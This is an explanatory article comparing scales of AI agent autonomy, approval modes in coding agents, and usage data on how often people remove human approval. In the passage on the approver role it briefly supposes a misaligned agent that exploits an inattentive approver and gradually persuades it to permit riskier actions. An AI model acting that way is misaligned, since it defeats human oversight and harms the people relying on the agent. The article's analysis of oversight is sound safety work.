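# Levels of autonomy for AI agents, and the risks of removing human approval too soon

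## What does it mean to give an AI agent autonomy?

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, changing files, sending messages and buying things. A chatbot that only answers questions leaves any action to the user, but an agent acts directly, so someone has to decide which actions need a person's approval before they take effect. Developers can require approval for every action, for a few kinds of action, or for none, and much of the current debate about agents is over how quickly to move from the first option to the last. Approving harmless steps all day is slow and may catch few problems, but an agent can do damage in a second that takes weeks to repair or can't be repaired.

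*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the word "agent" has no standard definition and compares two companies' versions. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which makes independence part of the meaning. Anthropic defines an agent as a system in which the language model directs its own process and use of tools. A broader definition, a model that acts through tools, is more useful for thinking about approval because it doesn't require independence. Under that definition, a model that must ask before every command is still an agent, and how much independence to give it remains an open choice.

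### One small task, step by step

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, follows a small repair from start to finish in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file of a program. (A test is a short piece of code that checks whether another piece of code behaves as it should.) The work then goes like this:

1. The model requests the command that runs the tests. The software around the model runs it and returns the output: three failures.
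2. The model requests the contents of the faulty file and of the file that holds the tests, and gets both.
3. The model requests an edit to the faulty file, then another test run. All three tests pass.
4. The model writes a closing message and requests no more tools, which ends the loop.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. On each pass, the model either produces a final answer or requests a tool, and the tool's result becomes part of the input for the next pass. Nobody writes the sequence of tool requests in advance, so the user does not know which commands will follow. The model can make hundreds of these requests before control returns to the user.

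The model only produces text, and the surrounding software executes the command, so developers can put a check between the request and its execution. If the check blocks a command in Claude Code, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

The repair above took five actions: two test runs, two file reads and an edit. The user's settings determine how many of these need approval. In Claude Code's Manual mode, file edits and shell commands need approval, so the user would be prompted three times to allow or refuse an action. In Anthropic's Accept edits mode, the edit no longer needs approval, which leaves two prompts. If the user has also put the test command on a list of trusted commands, there are none. In Auto mode, a classifier, a program that sorts actions by risk, reviews most actions in the background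 and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. These settings change the agent's autonomy, while the model, the tools and the bug stay the same.

### Capability, autonomy, access and reversibility

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to operate without its user's involvement. Capability is what the agent can do when tested. The paper argues that developers choose an agent's autonomy and need not let it rise automatically with capability. A highly capable agent can consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can work alone on a simple, well-defined job.

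Autonomy is easy to confuse with capability. Feng and colleagues also propose measuring autonomy by running the agent on test tasks without help, adding human involvement round by round until it passes, and assigning a level based on how much help it needed. But this procedure measures how well the agent performs alone, which is a capability. An agent could pass every task unaided and still be released with a requirement that a person approve each command.

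Feng and colleagues also contrast two agents. One can call only a calculator, and it runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums without supervision. The other has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback before it goes on. The calculator agent has more autonomy, even though the other has more of what they call agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, agency depends on the tools an agent has. A plainer word for this practical part is access, meaning the systems, data and permissions available to the agent.

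An agent often has much more access than its task needs. In a terminal, Claude Code can run any command its user could run. If the user can release software to customers from that terminal, an agent started to fix a test may be able to do so too.

The fourth property, whether an action can be undone, belongs to the action rather than the agent. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit, but there is no such copy for actions on databases, outside services and live deployments. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) argues that whether anyone can undo an action depends on what the tool does and what undoing it would take, not on who authorised it. For example, a payment that a person carefully approved is as hard to recover as one that an agent sent alone.

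Some actions can also be undone only for a limited time. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. If the user had checked a little earlier, the purchase might have been only a nuisance.

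Feng and colleagues treat autonomy (how much an agent does alone) and agency (what it can do) as properties that developers can set separately. Safin and Balta accept the distinction but object that neither can be set without considering the other. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a person has to correct it, so its developers should narrow what it can do. They find two combinations workable even under strict rules. The first is an agent that scans new legislation unattended and posts briefings but cannot change any official record. The second is a powerful agent that updates records or sends formal notices, but only when a person triggers each step. The difficult case is an agent that files contracts from start to finish by itself. Safin and Balta offer no measurements to support this design argument, but the reasoning seems right.

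Some risk schemes draw this distinction but lose it when they combine the scores into a single tier. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores autonomy, system reach, reversibility, "blast radius" (how far harm could spread) and eight other dimensions separately, from one to three. A three on any dimension puts the agent in the highest risk tier, so the unattended calculator lands in the same tier as an agent with full authority to make payments. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging could not hide a severe risk. That is a fair reason, but an organisation that used only the final tier would learn little about which agents it could safely leave unattended.

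### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

People who write about oversight describe the human's position relative to a loop, the agent's cycle of decision and action. A human *in* the loop must approve an action before it takes effect. A human *on* the loop watches the agent act and can step in. When the human is *out of* the loop, the agent acts with nobody watching in real time. By this usage, someone who only reads the agent's log the next morning is out of the loop.

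In the test repair, a person in the loop sits in the gap between the model's request for an edit and the edit itself. A person on the loop sees the edit go by and can press a key to stop the agent. A person who checks afterwards reads the changed file once the closing message has arrived. These are different jobs, and they go wrong for different reasons:

- Approval depends on understanding. Shavit and colleagues note that the user needs enough context to grasp what an action implies, and that a user with many decisions to make gives each one less thought. The resulting decline in attention goes by the name of approval fatigue.
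- Watching depends on speed. Pressing the stop key in Claude Code cancels the command that is running. It does nothing about a command that finished half a second ago.
- Checking afterwards depends on reversibility. Shavit and colleagues recommend a ledger of everything the agent did, which covers far more actions than approval can without slowing the work, but they add that actions which people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse.

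"Human-approved operation" means a person must agree before the agent's actions, or at least its consequential ones, take effect. "Unsupervised operation" means actions take effect with no prior approval and nobody watching. A sensible arrangement will often mix levels of oversight, so that an agent reads files freely, edits them subject to a later check, and waits for a person's approval before it acts on a live system.

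Automatic review doesn't fit these terms neatly. In Claude Code's Auto mode, a program does roughly the job of the person who used to approve actions. There is a human on the loop only while the user stays at the screen, though software still screens most of the actions after the user leaves.

### What earlier scales graded

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and examined how the human operator's role changes with the degree of automation. Their ten-level scale grades only how a decision is divided between human and computer. It runs from level one, where the human does the whole job, to level ten, where the computer decides, acts, and also decides whether to tell the human.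 At level five the computer acts if the human approves, at level six it gives the human time to stop it, and at level seven it acts and then reports. Much of today's argument about coding agents is about levels five to seven.

A single scale from one to ten doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A coding agent in Manual mode does the first three almost alone, and the person keeps a veto over only the last. The paper also proposes criteria for how far to automate. The main criteria are the effects on the person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria are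 the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its decisions.

The autonomy scale most people know is SAE J3016, which the standards body SAE International wrote for cars. Its six levels, numbered 0 to 5, grade who steers and brakes, who watches the road, who must take over when the system reaches its limits, and the conditions in which the system can drive. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but the human must take over on request. A level 4 car doesn't need a human to take over, provided it stays within the roads and weather it was designed for. An AI agent with access to a terminal usually has no such limits unless somebody sets them. Feng and colleagues instead grade the user's role, in five levels from operator to observer.

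### Handover, and what makes it premature

A handover is the change from requiring human approval for a given kind of task to letting the agent do it without prior approval. Because this happens separately for each kind of task, a team can hand over test runs this week and keep approving releases for years. A handover can also happen without anyone deciding on it. Claude Code's interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default, whereas earlier versions did so only for certain subscription plans. Installing an update may therefore cause a handover for a user on another plan who never chose a mode.

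A handover to an AI agent is premature until there is evidence of the agent's error rate in that setting and somebody has limited the damage it can do.

Error rates matter more for agents than for chatbots because agents chain actions together, and Shavit and colleagues warn that rare failures compound. If each action goes wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in $n$ actions is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1%, that chance is about 5% for the five-action test repair and about 40% for a fifty-action task.

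Elapsed time is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. If an agent has gone six months without an accident, it may have made only thirty changes to a database in that time. By a statistical rule of thumb, $n$ trials without an error rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about $3/n$, so the agent could still have an error rate of nearly one in ten. Three thousand error-free changes in one afternoon, on a realistic copy of the database, would lower that upper limit to one in a thousand. That is stronger evidence than the six months provide, as long as the copy resembles the original.

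Even a low error rate doesn't make an agent safe if a single mistake could do serious harm. An agent that errs once in ten thousand actions and takes a thousand actions a day will make its first mistake after ten days on average. This may not matter to its owner if the worst it can do is spoil a file that has a backup. But if the agent has the password to the only copy of the customer records, the owner should be very concerned. The remedy is to take away the password, since another ten days without a mistake would not reduce the damage the agent could do.

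Evidence also goes out of date, because an agent's past record doesn't cover a tool it has just been given. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue certificates that cap an agent's autonomy for a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these, such as a new tool that can manipulate a database, can void the certificate. Liu and colleagues likewise want a new assessment after any change in capabilities, tools or deployment.

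A period of human approval can provide some of the missing evidence if people record what they refuse and why. Shavit and colleagues advised in 2023 that users and deployers may need to rely on human approval for high-stakes actions while methods for testing agents are immature. This advice depends on approvers paying attention. If they click "allow" without reading, the agent builds up a clean record that is almost useless for estimating its error rate.

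## What are the levels between a person doing the work and an agent working alone?

Researchers usually divide the range between a person doing the work and an agent working alone into numbered levels. Several recent studies take their levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, in which Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade an agent by its user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses these five levels to describe autonomy, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies them to 30 publicly available agents.

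The five levels are easiest to compare if the model, its tools and its tasks stay the same and only the user's role changes. Suppose a mail-order kitchen equipment shop gives an agent its refund requests. About 200 arrive each morning, mostly for breakages and late parcels. The agent can read orders and courier records, write to customers and refund their cards. Its user is a clerk in the refunds office.

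### Five roles for the user

At level 1 the user is an operator. The clerk does all the planning, opens each request, decides what to check and decides whether the customer gets the money. The agent acts only on the clerk's command or approval. It can find the order, for instance, or pay out a sum the clerk has named. It may suggest a refund unprompted, but it must wait for approval before paying. It also leaves questions of preference to the clerk, such as whether a loyal customer deserves an exception. Feng and colleagues consider this level suitable for expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences, and for people who are still learning a skill.

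At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan for the morning's queue and the clerk edits it. The clerk might keep the angry letters and the expensive mixers and leave the late parcels to the agent. They then work in parallel and track each other's progress on a shared board. The agent stops when it meets an obstacle, such as an order number that matches no order, or when the clerk takes over a case. The clerk can take over at any moment and can rewrite anything the agent has drafted. But the definition of this level doesn't require the agent to ask before each refund in its own share of the queue.

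At level 3 the agent takes the lead and the user becomes a consultant. The agent proposes a way of handling the whole queue and asks the clerk for knowledge and preferences it lacks, such as how generous to be with a customer who complains a week after the deadline. It revises the plan, starts work and asks further questions as they arise. The clerk can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over a case or edit a reply directly. How well this works depends largely on whether the agent asks the right questions at the right time. Feng and colleagues suggest it may need a training period with its user first, but they don't specify how it should decide when to ask.

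At level 4 the user is only an approver. The agent makes its own plan, shows it to the user and starts without waiting for comments. It stops for the clerk only when it has failed at something, needs a password, or is about to take an action consequential enough to need approval. The clerk can specify some of those actions beforehand, such as any refund over $100. On a typical morning the agent might settle 190 requests by itself and ask the clerk for permission on ten. If a customer's $140 mixer arrived scratched, a level 3 agent would ask the clerk what to offer, while a level 4 agent would choose a full refund, ask the clerk to confirm it, and propose alternatives only if the clerk refused.

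At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent plans and carries out everything, including the $140 refund, and works around obstacles without asking for help, so if a card payment fails, it might send a gift voucher. The clerk can read the log and shut the agent down with an emergency switch but has no other control, and the switch can't recover money already sent. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks at this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think it may be justified when the agent works in a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world, or when someone can show that the user's interventions make the result worse, perhaps because the material is too complex for the user to follow.

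Feng and colleagues also sorted products as they stood in June 2025. They put Microsoft Copilot at level 1 and OpenAI's browser-using agent, Operator, at level 2. They put Google's Deep Research, which compiles reports, at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4.

On this scale, the agent begins to choose steps at level 2, where it shares the planning, and chooses most of them from level 3 onward. Prior approval disappears more gradually. At level 1 the user must command or approve every action. At levels 2 and 3 the user has a say over the plan, at level 4 over selected actions, and at level 5 there is no approval at all. The shift from human-approved to unsupervised operation therefore doesn't happen at any one level. For ordinary refunds it may happen as early as level 2. It has certainly happened by level 4, where 190 payments go out without anyone's agreement even though the level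 is named for approval.

A tool that asks before every command has no obvious place in these levels. In Manual mode, Claude Code works out how to repair a program, as an agent does at level 3 or 4. But it needs approval for each edit and shell command, a control that Feng and colleagues list under level 1. At level 4, their approver deals only with blockers and consequential actions. Claude Code stops too often to fit that description, but its user does too little of the planning for level 1. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry rates the tool from level 1 to level 4. It likens plan mode to a simple chatbot, and notes that with automatic approval the agent can take many steps without asking. It gives no separate level for the mode in which the agent works out the steps and a person approves each one.

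This gap is awkward because handovers most often start with an agent that works out what to do and a person who approves each action. Some other scales have a level for this arrangement.

### How other scales number the same agent

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that a team at the oil company ExxonMobil developed to review the company's own agents. Its Allowed Autonomy Levels, A1 to A5, grade how much an organisation permits an agent to do, given the risk and accountability the organisation will accept. Zheng and colleagues sum up the human's part at each level as "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off", and they expect most real applications to stay within the first three.

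A separate scale, C1 to C5, grades capability. An agent's capability sets its maximum autonomy level, and the company may choose a lower one. One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It plans several steps ahead and directs other agents, which puts it at C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unchecked repair could corrupt downstream data. Another system, which advises engineers on oil-field equipment, is capable enough for A3. The company keeps it at A2, where it can only recommend, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice once the equipment is in the well. Both cases support the claim by Feng and colleagues that autonomy is a design choice, because the company set each level below what the agent's capability allowed. They don't show that the lower levels prevented any accidents.

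A3 matters most for the removal of approval, and it is too broad. An A3 agent's actions must require human approval, be reversible, or come with some other way of limiting the harm. A refund agent that needs a clerk's approval for every payment qualifies, and so does one that pays without asking, if the shop can reverse the payments. A shop could therefore stop requiring approval altogether without changing the agent's level.

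*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines levels from A0 to A4. An A2 agent can take a consequential action only after a person approves it or an equivalent outside check confirms it, while an A3 agent can act alone within set limits. The paper presents these levels as specific to its own system.

An older scale, from the 2023 "Levels of AGI" proposal by Morris and colleagues, grades the AI's role instead of the user's. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.) Lassiter and Bent reproduce the scale in their survey. It uses the word "agent" only for its top level, full autonomy, but usage has since changed, and many of today's agents stop for approval. The scale also links higher levels of autonomy to more capable systems. Feng and colleagues object that powerful models can make effective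 agents at every level, including the low ones.

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Zheng and colleagues: what the organisation allows | *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*: freedom to take consequential actions | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | (none) | Observes only | No AI |
| 1 | Operator | Single tasks on command | Analyses and recommends | Tool |
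| 2 | Collaborator | Recommendations; people do the acting | Acts only after approval | Consultant |
| 3 | Consultant | Multi-step work with approval, reversibility or mitigation | Acts alone within set limits | Collaborator |
| 4 | Approver | Pursuit of a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single actions | Acts alone and delegates to other agents | Expert, which leads while a person guides |
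| 5 | Observer | Operations under policies that people set beforehand | (none) | Agent, fully autonomous |

Even the terms conflict, since "consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 of the 2023 scale and to the human at level 3 of the scale by Feng and colleagues.

The scales differ more seriously in the numbers they give the same agent. For example, a refund agent might read each request, gather the evidence and decide the amount by itself, but need the clerk's approval before each payment. Feng and colleagues' definitions make it level 4, because the payment is the consequential action. It is A3 on Zheng and colleagues' scale and A2 in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*.

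Suppose the shop stops requiring approval for refunds under $100. This is a large change, because most payments will then go out without the clerk seeing them first. Yet the agent stays at level 4 on the user-role scale, because it still asks about larger sums. It can also stay at A3 under ExxonMobil's scheme if the shop can recover the money. Only the scale with a separate level for prior approval reflects the change, with small refunds moving from A2 to A3. An auditor who knew only that an agent was "at A3" couldn't tell whether a person approved all of its payments or none of them.

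Other scales differ more because they measure different things. Lassiter and Bent sort autonomy scales into those based on how well the agent performs tasks, the AI's role, and the user's role. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) belongs to the first group because it treats autonomy as the most complex task that an agent can reliably handle without help. For anyone deciding what to approve, this definition measures capability rather than autonomy, since a refund agent would count as more autonomous when its model improves, even if the clerk still approves every payment.

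An agent can even have a low autonomy level when people have very little control over it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that send email, run shell commands and manage files on their own, and rates them level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5 by a researcher named Mirsky. To reach level 3 on that scale, an agent must recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person. These agents couldn't do that reliably, so they got a low rating for lacking a safety skill. A reader who knew only the user-role scale would take "level 2" to mean close collaboration with a human.

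The scales also differ at the top and in the middle. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes four stages: assisted, collaborative, supervised and governed. High-risk actions may still need explicit human approval at the governed stage, so an agent there could be one level below the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani's guide for software developers, coding agents that keep working until they meet a measurable goal are at level 3. Zheng and colleagues place agents that pursue a goal without approval for individual steps at A4.

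Translating between scales also takes judgment. Staufer and colleagues chose systems for their index using Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's description of "intermediate autonomy", in which a system does most tasks independently but relies on people for critical decisions. They equated this with level 2 on the user-role scale, but it is level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scale, as Lassiter and Bent reproduce it.

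A level number on its own is therefore close to useless in a contract, a company policy or a law. People who have never seen any of the scales can understand a rule such as "The agent may refund up to $100 without approval" and check whether the agent complies.

### What a single level leaves out

Even when everyone uses the same scale, an agent usually has more than one level. The shop's agent might read orders and pay small refunds without approval, need approval for large refunds, and have no permission to close an account. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the products they examined operate across a range of levels. They rated OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on the user's behalf, from level 2 to level 4. They rated HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, at levels 1 to 3 while a user is designing an agent and at level 5 once automatic triggers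 start that agent. They also warn that when one chat window handles both simple questions and independent action on the web, users may not foresee which requests will have consequences in the real world.

The natural fix is to grade individual actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers AI systems that write, defend and attack software, sets a maximum level for each class of action in each phase of a program's life. It also separates two arrangements that the user-role scale doesn't clearly distinguish. At its level 2 a person approves each action, while at its level 3 a person defines a set of reversible actions with limited consequences beforehand, can halt the agent as it works, and checks a sample of the results. Safin and Balta take a similar approach with checkpoints, which are fixed pauses where the agent must wait for a person however confident it is. Adding a checkpoint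 moves that step toward the approver level and removing one moves it toward the observer level, without changing the rest of the job.

Grading actions answers the objection well, though it gives up some of the simplicity that made levels attractive. A shop would need a list of what its agent can do before grading anything, but it probably needs that list anyway.

It is also impossible to infer an agent's access from its autonomy level. Two refund agents could both be at level 4, with one paying from a prepaid account that holds $500 and the other from the shop's main account. Feng and colleagues would accept this, since they regard autonomy and access as things that can be set separately, but anyone who reports only the autonomy level leaves out the agent's access.

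Safin and Balta supply a scale for the other. They keep the five user roles, with some changes, and add five levels of what they call agency:

1. The agent works only from material that someone gives it.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records.
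5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

In the shop, looking up an order is level 3 agency, preparing a refund that the clerk can still amend is level 4, and paying it is level 5. Knowing both an agent's autonomy level and its agency level is much more informative than knowing either alone. An observer-level agent with level 3 agency can misread an order but can't pay anyone, while the same agent with level 5 agency can empty the account overnight. Agents with level 5 agency can also differ greatly in how much money they can reach, so their descriptions should include the amount.

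Approvals can also differ greatly in size. At level 4, the agent might ask the clerk to approve all 200 refunds in one prompt. One click would then release 200 payments, and the agent would still formally be under human approval. If each refund independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in the batch is $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. A clerk who checks only the total is unlikely to find a mistake. An agent that sends 200 separate prompts could have the same level and error rate, but the clerk would at least be able to look at each refund.

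Feng and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Some AI companies' safety policies treat an agent's ability to complete a task alone, such as earning its own revenue, as a warning sign. Under such a policy, a level 5 agent that earns money unaided looks more dangerous than a level 4 agent that fails to. But they point out that the risks are similar if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to succeed. They conclude that evaluators should consider how much help an agent needed as well as whether it succeeded unaided. This is a good answer for testing, but they also in effect admit that the line between approver and observer can mean very little in practice, depending on what a single approval allows the agent to do.

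They raise three other difficulties with the approver role and leave them open. The user may stop paying attention and approve everything, which they call "rubber stamping". The agent may not recognise which actions are consequential, and so never ask about them. And a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, might learn to exploit an inattentive approver and gradually persuade them to allow riskier actions. Setting the conditions for approval in advance, as their level 4 permits, helps with the second difficulty when someone can foresee the dangerous actions. A fixed limit of $100 doesn't rely on the agent's judgment about which refunds matter, provided that the software around the agent enforces it, but a clerk who has stopped reading the requests may still approve refunds above the limit.

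Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. Level 4 therefore guarantees human approval only if somebody has also specified that the approver is human. If the shop put a customer-service agent in front of the refund agent to pass along requests and answer its prompts, the refund agent would still be at level 4, with an approver, though no person had approved anything. The definition makes sense for systems of several agents, which Feng and colleagues wanted their framework to cover.

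*From Tool to Agent* (2026), which examines how workers experience these systems, observes that the person using an agent is not always the one who chose its autonomy level, benefits from it or answers for the results. In the shop, a manager might set the $100 limit to save wages, while the clerk gets the approval prompts and is blamed for a bad refund. In the user-role scale, one user sets the conditions and gives the approvals, but in a company these are often different people with different reasons to say yes.

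The most general objection is to grading autonomy on a single scale, which implies that more automation always means less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that a system can have high levels of both. It quotes a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, that called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development.

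The refund agent could be highly automated and still leave the clerk a great deal of control. Suppose it settles every claim without asking, but the clerk can watch a running total, change the rules at any time, take over a single case and cancel any payment for 24 hours. Feng and colleagues have no level for this arrangement, because their observer can intervene only by shutting everything down. Safin and Balta do allow their observer to intervene at level 5.

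Feng and colleagues' line does follow from their definition. If autonomy means operating without the user's involvement, more autonomy must mean less involvement. But they also write that involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision, and a person can give up one kind and keep another. The clerk in the example has given up prior approval but can still intervene. A scale that combines the different kinds of involvement can make it look as though removing approval removes the other kinds too.

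*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* also cites a rule of thumb that gives a practical reason to avoid that. The rule, named after the roboticist Robin Murphy, says that any robotic system in use will fall short of its intended autonomy, and that people will then lack good ways to coordinate with it when they have to solve the problem. The rule concerns robots, but the same thing could easily happen in a refunds office. If the agent meets a kind of claim that its designers didn't anticipate, a clerk whose only control is the off switch must either let it continue or stop all 200 refunds. A way to take over one case costs little to build and would leave the other 199 customers unaffected.

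## How much autonomy do agents get in practice, and how fast is it rising?

Scales of autonomy describe what users could allow an agent to do. Measuring what they do allow requires records of agents at work, and the companies that sell the agents hold most of those records. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which used two sets of data. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow sessions from the first request to the last action. It also sampled 998,481 individual actions from its API, the interface through which other companies build products on its models. This sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't reliably link one action to the next, so it couldn't see how a task unfolded.

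For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the records. A Claude model classified them, for example by whether a person had any part in an action, and the researchers checked its classifications against internal data where they could. Running times don't depend on these classifications because they come directly from the logs.

### Approvals and interruptions

When Anthropic gathered the data, Claude Code asked for approval by default, but users could turn off all the prompts. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

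Anthropic takes this as a sign that people gradually build trust, which may be right, but the published curve can't separate growing trust from differences between heavy and light users. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have disliked the approval prompts from the start.

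Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch between when Claude starts working and when it stops. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they approve fewer individual steps and instead intervene when something goes wrong. On this reading, they move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

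The evidence for that shift is weaker than the evidence for the rise in auto-approval. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of the interruptions that Anthropic sampled. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% figure holds for experienced users, they corrected or informed the agent in about 3% of turns. The logs don't record whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns that ran without interruption. The auto-approval and interruption rates are also averages over many people, so the users who interrupt may not be the ones who switched off the approval prompts.

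Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches. It asked for approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%.

In the API sample, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", a looser test than prior approval. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported involvement when there was none but was nearly always right when it reported none. At least a quarter of the actions therefore probably ran with no visible human involvement, although some customers may review the results later, where Anthropic can't see it. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

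In the sample, 0.8% of the API actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could easily be far higher, because one task can involve many actions. If irreversible actions were spread randomly across tasks, a task of 100 actions would have a $1-0.992^{100}$, or about 55%, chance of including at least one. The true share is probably lower, because irreversible actions almost certainly cluster in certain kinds of work. Nearly half the sampled actions were in software engineering, and some of the riskiest seem to have been security tests.

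A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), shows more clearly which decisions people hand over. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Users who seemed expert in the task got about 12 actions per prompt, and novices got about five. The sample leaves out non-interactive use, where a program starts the agent. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity, and it is probably where people watch least.

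### Is there a deployment overhang?

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The growth was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. New users may have held the median down, but there is no evidence in these figures that typical requests were running longer.

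Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Besides the length of the longest turns, it points to their steady growth. They didn't jump whenever a new model came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. It also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time. By comparison, the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

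Anthropic warns that these last two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's five hours is how long a person would need to do the work, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. A model that did five hours of human work in 20 minutes would appear in the log as a 20-minute turn, even if its user had given it the hardest task it could do.

Long runs can also involve very little work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* examined Claude Code records from client companies in spring 2026 and found a median run length of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process to finish, and another was waking every ten minutes to check on something and producing no output. Jellyfish counts idle gaps as running time, so its 94 minutes does not mean that Anthropic's figure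 of 45 minutes has doubled.

Jellyfish Research also classed 83% of the longest turns as having low supervision, meaning the user was active for at most 30% of the turn. The figure is high partly because the same amount of typing takes up a smaller share of a longer turn. Five minutes is most of an eight-minute turn but only about 5% of a 94-minute one. The measure also doesn't count watching the screen without typing as activity.

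The effect of new models is less clear in the Jellyfish data. The longest turns lasted between 70 and 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6. They rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using Opus 4.7, then settled near 90. The jump is evidence against the smooth growth Anthropic describes, but the longest turns had already reached 90 minutes with Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* uses a unit closer to METR's. It estimates how long a person would need for the tasks users gave its coding agent, Codex. By May 2026, 70.2% of sampled individual users had made at least one request estimated to take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one estimated to take more than eight hours. Measured this way, the gap between what agents can attempt and what people ask of them looks much smaller. But one large request is enough to put a user in these groups, and the figures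 don't show how many of the requests succeeded.

A larger problem is that METR's result measures only whether agents finish a task, while "handle" can also mean finishing it without doing damage. Half the attempts at the five-hour tasks fail, in an idealised setting where failure has no consequences. In a live system, a failed attempt can do damage, and how much depends on the agent's access.

Anthropic's best evidence from real work comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Less intervention didn't ruin the results, but better models could explain both changes. A Claude model also judged which tasks succeeded, and the comparison doesn't cover harmful side effects.

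The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and OpenAI have made similar arguments. All three companies sell agents and would gain if customers agreed. There probably is an overhang in programming, where tests catch many mistakes before anyone relies on the code. The usage data can't show how much of it people could use safely, because they don't include error rates for particular settings or an estimate of the possible damage.

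### Permission settings and the new defaults

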